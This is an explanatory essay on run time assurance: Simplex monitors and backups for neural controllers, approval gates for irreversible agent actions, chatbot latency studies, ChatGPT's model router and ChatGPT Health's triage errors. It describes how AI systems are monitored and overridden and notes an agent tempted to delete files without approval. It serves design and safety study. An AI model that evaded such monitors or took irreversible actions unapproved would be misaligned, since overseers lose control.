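Simplex is one form of *run time assurance*, which means monitoring a system while it operates and stepping in before it becomes unsafe. Engineers disagree about how much they need to prove about the backup in advance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one group wants to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup thoroughly. Another group doesn't assume that the backup is safe, so it has the system store the most recently computed safe path and return to that path whenever necessary.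 A car could do this by accepting a new plan only if the plan ends in a safe stop, and otherwise continuing with the last plan it accepted.

### Fast monitors for neural networks

The monitor can be far faster than the controller it supervises. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a small neural network to balance a pendulum upright on the end of a rotating arm. The pendulum falls quickly if the controller makes a mistake.

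The monitor calculates an instability index from the pendulum's position and speed. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which a simple backup controller can recover. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands control back when it falls below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds keeps the system from constantly switching between controllers.

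Calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds. The neural network took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds to produce a command, just within the 4,000-microsecond control cycle. Because this time varied so much, the monitor also checked every 2,000 microseconds that new commands were still arriving. A late command could trigger the backup even if the command was good. In one demonstration, somebody pushed the pendulum and the network started to lose control of it. The backup steadied the pendulum and then returned control to the network.

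The monitor and backup also ran in a separate part of the computer, so that a crash or cyberattack affecting the network's software wouldn't stop them. This separation is essential because, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, Simplex guarantees safety only if the monitor and backup run correctly in every control cycle.

A much slower model could fit into the same arrangement if it made only decisions that could wait. A reasoning model that took two seconds could choose a lane for a turn half a kilometre ahead, while a faster controller handled the steering and brakes. But in those two seconds a car at 20 metres a second travels 40 metres, and a pedestrian can walk across most of a lane. The monitor would have to check the model's plan against everyone's current position, because the plan would be based on positions from two seconds earlier.

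### Reducing needless braking

Perception Simplex adapts the design to cars with a simple lidar detector that looks for obstacles the neural network has missed. Mathematical analysis shows how far away the detector is certain to pick up an obstacle of a given height, which determines how fast the car can safely drive.

Suppose the detector is certain to pick up an obstacle 50 centimetres tall from 40 metres away, but one 30 centimetres tall only from 20 metres. If it takes a reading every half second and the car brakes as in the earlier example, the car can drive at up to about 73 km/h and still stop for the taller obstacle. It has to stay below about 49 km/h to stop for the shorter one.

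Perception Simplex often brakes unnecessarily because it treats an obstacle anywhere in view as a reason to brake, and stopping the car is its only response. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two changes, one of which is to have the safety system warn the main planner of the danger and let the planner try another plan before overriding it. Replanning takes time, so the warning has to come early enough for the safety system to still stop the car if the new plan is unsafe.

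The other change uses the neural network's lane detection to decide how serious an obstacle is. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores one further away. Bansal and colleagues report that using lane information reduced unnecessary caution in simulations of roads without other traffic.

This improvement makes the safety system depend partly on the neural network. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if only the obstacle detection fails. If lane detection fails too, neither version guarantees safety, and the new one can be more dangerous. Suppose a lane fault alone leads to danger 20% of the time and a missed obstacle alone does so 50% of the time. If both happen, the probability of danger is 60% with no safety system, 20% with Perception Simplex, and 40% with the new version if the wrong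 lane information also misleads it half of the time.

Bansal and colleagues also prove that the safety system must not use information from any component that feeds the neural network's obstacle detector, because a single fault could then make both miss the same obstacle. Language models that check each other's answers have a similar weakness when they make the same mistakes.

### How the monitor and fallback can fail

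A monitor with the wrong limits may act too late. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example waits until an obstacle is 30.6 metres away, but the road is wet and the car slows by only 4 metres per second each second. The car needs 52 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 47 km/h, even though the monitor and backup worked as designed. Worn brakes or a damaged tyre could have the same effect. A safer monitor would estimate the road's grip as the car drove and set the limit from the lowest plausible value.

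The guarantee also covers only the dangers the designers included. Bansal and colleagues assume that obstacles don't move, although their results also apply to obstacles moving away from the car. They say this suits highways with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. They also say that people or vehicles crossing the car's path remain an unsolved problem. The guarantee therefore wouldn't have covered the woman in Tempe.

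Some machines have no fallback that is always safe. A car can stop on a quiet street, but stopping on a railway crossing could be worse than carrying on. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so the backup on the 777 has to be able to fly the plane. If the only safe action takes time, such as reaching the next lay-by, the monitor has to intervene while that action is still possible.

Needless stops can also cause crashes. Suppose another car is following 25 metres behind at the same speed, 20 metres a second, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. She travels 30 metres before she brakes, so if both cars brake equally hard, she hits the car in front.

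Even a very low false alarm rate can cause many needless stops, because the monitor makes so many decisions. At two decisions a second, or 7,200 an hour, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means about seven needless stops an hour. A designer could prevent many of them by requiring two alarms in a row before the car brakes hard. The second reading would take another half a second, or 10 metres at this speed, so the car should brake gently while it waits.

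### Software agents can usually wait

Sha also discusses a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. Nobody can verify in advance that a patient will press the button sensibly, so the pump has to be safe whatever she does. One way to ensure this is to limit the dose. If the pump blocks a request, she may be in pain for longer, but the limit prevents an overdose.

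Most software agents are more like the pump than the car, because doing nothing is usually safe. If an agent waits for permission before deleting a file, the file stays where it is. The designer can let the agent carry out actions that are easy to undo and have them checked afterwards, but require approval before any action that can't be undone.

Such a rule needn't take much time. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's study, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need approval for about 8 of them. At two minutes each, those approvals would take 16 minutes a day, while approving every action would take 33 hours. Asking less often may also make each approval more careful. The NTSB says people are very poor at watching automated systems for failures and get worse as failures become rarer, and someone approving a thousand mostly harmless actions has much the same problem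 as the operator in Tempe.

The share of irreversible actions could be much higher for an agent that sends emails or makes payments. The rule also depends on classifying actions correctly. If the software labels one in eight irreversible actions as reversible, the agent in this example takes one irreversible action a day without approval. The software should therefore treat an action as irreversible when it is unsure.

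Whether an action can be undone often depends on what the agent has already done. Suppose a company has two copies of its customer records. Deleting one is reversible because the company can restore it from the other, but if the agent then deletes the other copy, the records are gone. A rule based only on the command could allow both deletions, because the two commands look the same. The monitor should instead check that the company would still have a usable copy afterwards, which is the software equivalent of staying within a recovery region.

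Backups can make approval unnecessary. Suppose 1% of the deletions an agent proposes are wrong, and a person's approval costs $5 per deletion and catches 80% of the mistakes. If a wrong deletion permanently destroys data worth $100,000, approval prevents an average loss of $800 per proposed deletion. If the data can be restored from a backup for $300, approval prevents an average loss of only $2.40, which is less than the $5 it costs.

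That is true only if the backup works. If one restoration in 50 fails and the data is lost, a wrong deletion costs an average of $2,300. Approval then prevents an average loss of $18.40 and is again worth its cost. The company should regularly test that it can restore its data, and keep at least one backup where the agent can't delete or overwrite it. It should also check how recent that backup is, because restoring it loses any work done since it was made.

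Some actions that look reversible aren't. An agent that accidentally publishes a password can delete the page, but somebody may already have copied the password. Changing the password would prevent further access but couldn't undo anything an intruder had already done.

Waiting isn't always harmless for software either. Suppose an agent manages a server whose disk will be full in 20 minutes, which will take down the company's website. The agent could free space by deleting old files, but the person who has to approve this is at lunch. The designer shouldn't let the agent delete the files just because the deadline has arrived. A better fallback would be to move them to another disk or pause the program that is filling the server, provided the website can run without it. Either step gives the person time to decide, and she can reverse it when she gets back.

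## Conversation and exploratory use

A chatbot's answer has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it. When people draft an email, brainstorm or ask something out of curiosity, they can often judge the answer as they read. If a slogan is dull, the user ignores it or asks for another, which takes a few seconds. A separate check would usually take more time than it saved.

Fast answers also leave time for several attempts. Suppose a fast model takes 10 seconds to write a slogan and the user likes 20% of its slogans, while a slow model takes 60 seconds and the user likes 50%. If the user needs 5 seconds to judge each slogan, four attempts with the fast model take a minute and give a 59% chance of at least one the user likes. One attempt with the slow model takes 65 seconds and gives a 50% chance. But if the models were writing essays that took two minutes to read, one slow attempt would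 take three minutes, which is enough time for only one fast attempt.

Asking for several answers works only if they differ and the user can recognise a good one. Asking five times what year a film came out doesn't help someone who can't tell the right year from a wrong one.

A poor first attempt can also help people work out what they want. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for three tasks each. Those with creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, sent about two prompts per task. Only 16 people ever asked the model to regenerate an answer, so people seem to prefer writing a new prompt to repeating the old one. Delay may discourage this kind of exploration. Tan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with interactive charts, in which an extra half second per action made people explore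 the data less widely and learn less from it.

### How delay affects judgement and use

Tan and colleagues also varied the delay before the first word of each answer appeared, but kept the speed of the text the same after that. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 9-second group also found the answers more useful than the 2-second group. The delay had no detectable effect on trust or on the number of prompts people sent.

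The same model wrote all the answers, so their quality should have been similar. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. However, the differences in ratings were small. The participants were also paid to finish the tasks, so the experiment couldn't show whether ordinary users would have given up.

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared how people reacted to identical text shown at different speeds. They used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. To save money, the site sometimes reused an answer that the same model had already given to the same question. A new answer appeared gradually and typically took 4.3 seconds to finish, while a stored one typically filled the screen in 0.3 seconds. Visitors were shown one kind or the other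 at random.

Visitors judged 265 texts at two display speeds. The texts won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared almost at once. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to call the faster version incorrect, although the words were the same. The questions were mostly short ones that many people had asked, so the effect could differ for longer or more personal questions.

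Chen and colleagues studied delays caused by busy servers when text was already appearing gradually, and found that longer waits brought no detectable gain in votes. When the wait doubled, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1%. Most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were about one to two minutes.

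They found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share. Users were 2.2 percentage points less likely to send another message after the slowest tenth of replies than after the fastest tenth. Some people may have stopped because they had what they needed, so ending a conversation sooner doesn't always leave the user worse off.

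User ratings are a poor way to decide whether a check is worthwhile. A program might verify a calculation in 20 milliseconds, yet users could find an unchecked answer more thoughtful because it took 9 seconds to start. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants took a chatbot's visible thinking time as a sign of effort, and this affected how much they trusted its suggestions. A designer who adds a delay to make an answer seem careful misleads users about how thoroughly it was checked. It would be better to grade a sample of answers and tell users what a check tested.

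### How OpenAI routed ChatGPT requests

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a *router*, a program that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Fortune (2025) reported that the router was meant to switch to deeper reasoning when needed. According to the news site The Decoder, some users found it opaque and unreliable, and some suspected that OpenAI was using it to save money. OpenAI responded by letting people choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes.

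In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. The main example was a conversation in which the system detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. By the end of the month, it was testing this routing. In a post reproduced in Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

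The router switched to a more careful model when the stakes were higher, but the reply was still a fast answer because nothing tested it before release. The router also couldn't help when it failed to detect distress. In October, OpenAI updated the default model itself, which could help in those cases too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65 to 80% drop, by the company's own measure, in responses that fell short of its standards.

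In December, OpenAI stopped using a router to automatically switch users of the free plan and Go, its cheapest paid plan, to a reasoning model. Those users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected the reasoning model themselves. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router, and that it had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%.

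Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default* quotes a release note in which OpenAI said it made this change to "maximise choice". The Decoder cited an unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, which the site attributed to slow responses. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.2 Instant matched or beat its reasoning models on most of its safety tests. OpenAI didn't mention the separate routing for distress in the quoted note.

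The reported fall in use fits Chen and colleagues' finding that long waits discourage people from continuing. But the report comes from one unnamed source, and reasoning models also cost OpenAI more to run. Daily use is also a poor measure of whether the extra reasoning was worthwhile, because a company can see within days that people dislike waiting but may never hear from someone who acted on a wrong answer.

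OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* describe a similar arrangement in September 2026. Free and Go users can select "Think" for a harder question, and the text chat controls let people choose a model and a level of reasoning effort from the options in their plan. This leaves much of the decision to the user, who is often better placed than the system to judge what is at stake. However, The Decoder says most users don't know that ChatGPT offers models with different abilities. Before the router, hardly any free users chose the slower ones.

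### When a casual question has high stakes

People can ask the same question for very different reasons. Someone who asks whether two painkillers are safe together may be curious, or may be about to take them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, says the ideal penalty for a mistake might reflect the likely harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

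A system can misjudge the danger even when the topic is obviously serious. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of its advice in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the test the first independent safety evaluation of the tool.

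The researchers wrote 60 scenarios across 21 medical fields, and three doctors decided how urgent each one was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. According to TechBriefly (2026), the team presented each scenario under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and access to insurance, for a total of 960 responses. You Can Know Things' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies* lists the four recommendations ChatGPT Health had to choose from: staying at home, making a routine appointment within a few weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately.

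AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and too much in 65% of non-urgent cases. It did well on the two intermediate levels of urgency. The missed emergencies included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and impending respiratory failure, for which the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (Digital Health, *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*). Ramaswamy said it handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but struggled when the danger was less obvious. It also showed crisis alerts inconsistently when a scenario involved suicidal thoughts, according to NDTV (2026).

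These results suggest that the tool tended towards the middle of the scale, so making every recommendation more urgent would reduce missed emergencies but worsen the over-triage of non-urgent cases. A non-urgent case counts as over-triaged even if the tool only suggested a routine appointment, so the 65% doesn't mean most healthy people would be sent to an emergency department.

The 52% is also less precise than 960 responses might suggest. Each scenario appeared 16 times, so a few difficult emergencies could account for many of the mistakes. Clinicians wrote the scenarios, whereas a real patient might leave out the symptom that matters, or might mention it if the chatbot asked.

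The study shows a problem with using a model's own judgement of urgency to decide which answers to check. If a router made the same mistakes as ChatGPT Health, it would classify about half of the emergencies as less serious. The study didn't test whether slower answers would be safer.

A long check could endanger someone who is struggling to breathe. The better fallback is to tell the person immediately to get emergency help, even if the cause is unclear. Suppose a needless emergency visit costs $1,000 and delaying treatment for a real emergency costs $100,000. The chatbot should recommend going whenever the chance of an emergency is above about 1%. That threshold could send many people to hospital needlessly, so the chatbot might direct less clear cases to a nurse by phone, provided one answers quickly.

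OpenAI says a message can look harmless when the warning sign is in an earlier conversation, so ChatGPT can use short notes about earlier safety concerns in rare, high-risk situations. It keeps these notes only for a limited time. They can't help when someone's first message doesn't mention the danger.

### Asking one question first

A chatbot can sometimes find out what is at stake by asking. For the painkillers, it could ask, "Are you about to take these?"

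Suppose 1,000 people ask about the painkillers, and 10 of them are about to take the tablets. A wrong answer costs each of those 10 an average of $5,000 and each of the others $1. The model gets 4% of its answers wrong. The designer can use the earlier 30-second check, which catches 80% of mistakes and costs $1 per answer, including handling flags. Asking the question takes 5 seconds of each person's time, valued at $1 a minute.

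| Policy | Total cost for 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Check nobody's answer | $2,040 |
| Check everybody's answer | $1,408 |
| Ask everybody, then check the answers for the 10 | $533 |

Asking works well here because it takes much less time than the check and separates the few dangerous cases from the rest. But some people will misunderstand the question or change their minds later. Each of the 10 who wrongly says no adds $159 to the expected cost, so asking is cheaper than checking everybody only if no more than five of them do so.

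A chatbot shouldn't ask about the stakes every time. Over a thousand questions about films, asking would cost $83, while the mistakes would cost only $40. The designer should have the chatbot ask only on topics where the answer could change what the system does next.

Common tests may discourage developers from building models that ask for clarification. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that most popular tests mark each answer only as right or wrong. A model that asks a clarifying question gets no credit, even if a good human adviser would have done the same.

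### Correcting and labelling answers

Another option is to show the answer immediately, check it in the background and correct it if necessary, but the user may be gone by then. In WildChat, people sent another message after only 17.6% of first replies. If the chatbot waited until the user's next message to mention a correction, and the check caught 80% of mistakes, about 14% of the people with wrong answers would find out.

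The correction should therefore appear on the original answer as soon as the check finishes, perhaps with a notification on the user's phone. This could work for a recipe for tomorrow's dinner, because the user has time to see the correction before cooking, but not for a question about whether a wild mushroom is safe if the person is about to eat it.

The chatbot can also mark the parts of an answer that nobody has checked. A warning under every answer that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help the user decide which statement to look up. For the child's dose, it would be more useful to say that a calculator had confirmed the arithmetic but nobody had confirmed the strength of the medicine in the bottle. ChatGPT has shown users which model wrote an answer, but users can't tell from that whether the answer was checked.

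Tan and colleagues describe a study that used coloured highlights to show confidence levels, omissions and disputed claims. The highlights slowed readers enough to encourage critical reading, but people skimmed when there were too few and found them a burden when there were too many. A designer could start by marking only unchecked claims that would do harm if wrong, such as claims about doses, deadlines or legal requirements.

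### Declining below a stated confidence

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling a model how confident it must be before it answers. If that confidence is t, a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

Let p be the model's probability of being right. Answering has a higher expected score than declining when:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

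Multiplying both sides by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding gives p − pt > t − pt, and adding pt to both sides leaves:

p > t

The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a mistake loses 1 point, at 0.75 it loses 3, and at 0.9 it loses 9. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which doesn't match its formula.) At t = 0 there is no penalty, so the model should always make its best guess, as it would when brainstorming.

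Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of five questions and a 60% chance on each of another five. If each right answer earns one point and mistakes lose nothing, the model should answer all ten, because its expected score is 7.75, compared with 4.75 for answering only the first five. If each mistake loses nine points, answering all ten has an expected score of −12.5, and answering only the first five has an expected score of 2.5. The usual way of marking tests, which counts only right answers, therefore rewards the guesses that would do the most damage when mistakes are serious.

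Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They told the models how much credit they would get for declining to answer, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for mistakes. The models declined more often as this credit rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

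A negative score with a 3-point penalty means that more than a quarter of the attempted answers were wrong, even though the models should have answered only when more than 75% sure. All four models now have successors, which may do better. A designer still shouldn't assume that a model will meet a confidence threshold just because the instructions contain one.

Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, compare the two answers, and decline if they disagreed. This reduced mistakes but also lost some correct answers, so it lowered ordinary accuracy. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the method improved every model's score at every penalty for mistakes. The comparison delays the answer, so it is better suited to a question about medicine than to a request for slogans.

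Declining to answer can also do harm. If someone with chest pain asks a chatbot what is causing it, "I don't know" might lead him to wait at home. The chatbot can decline to name a cause and still tell him to call an ambulance.
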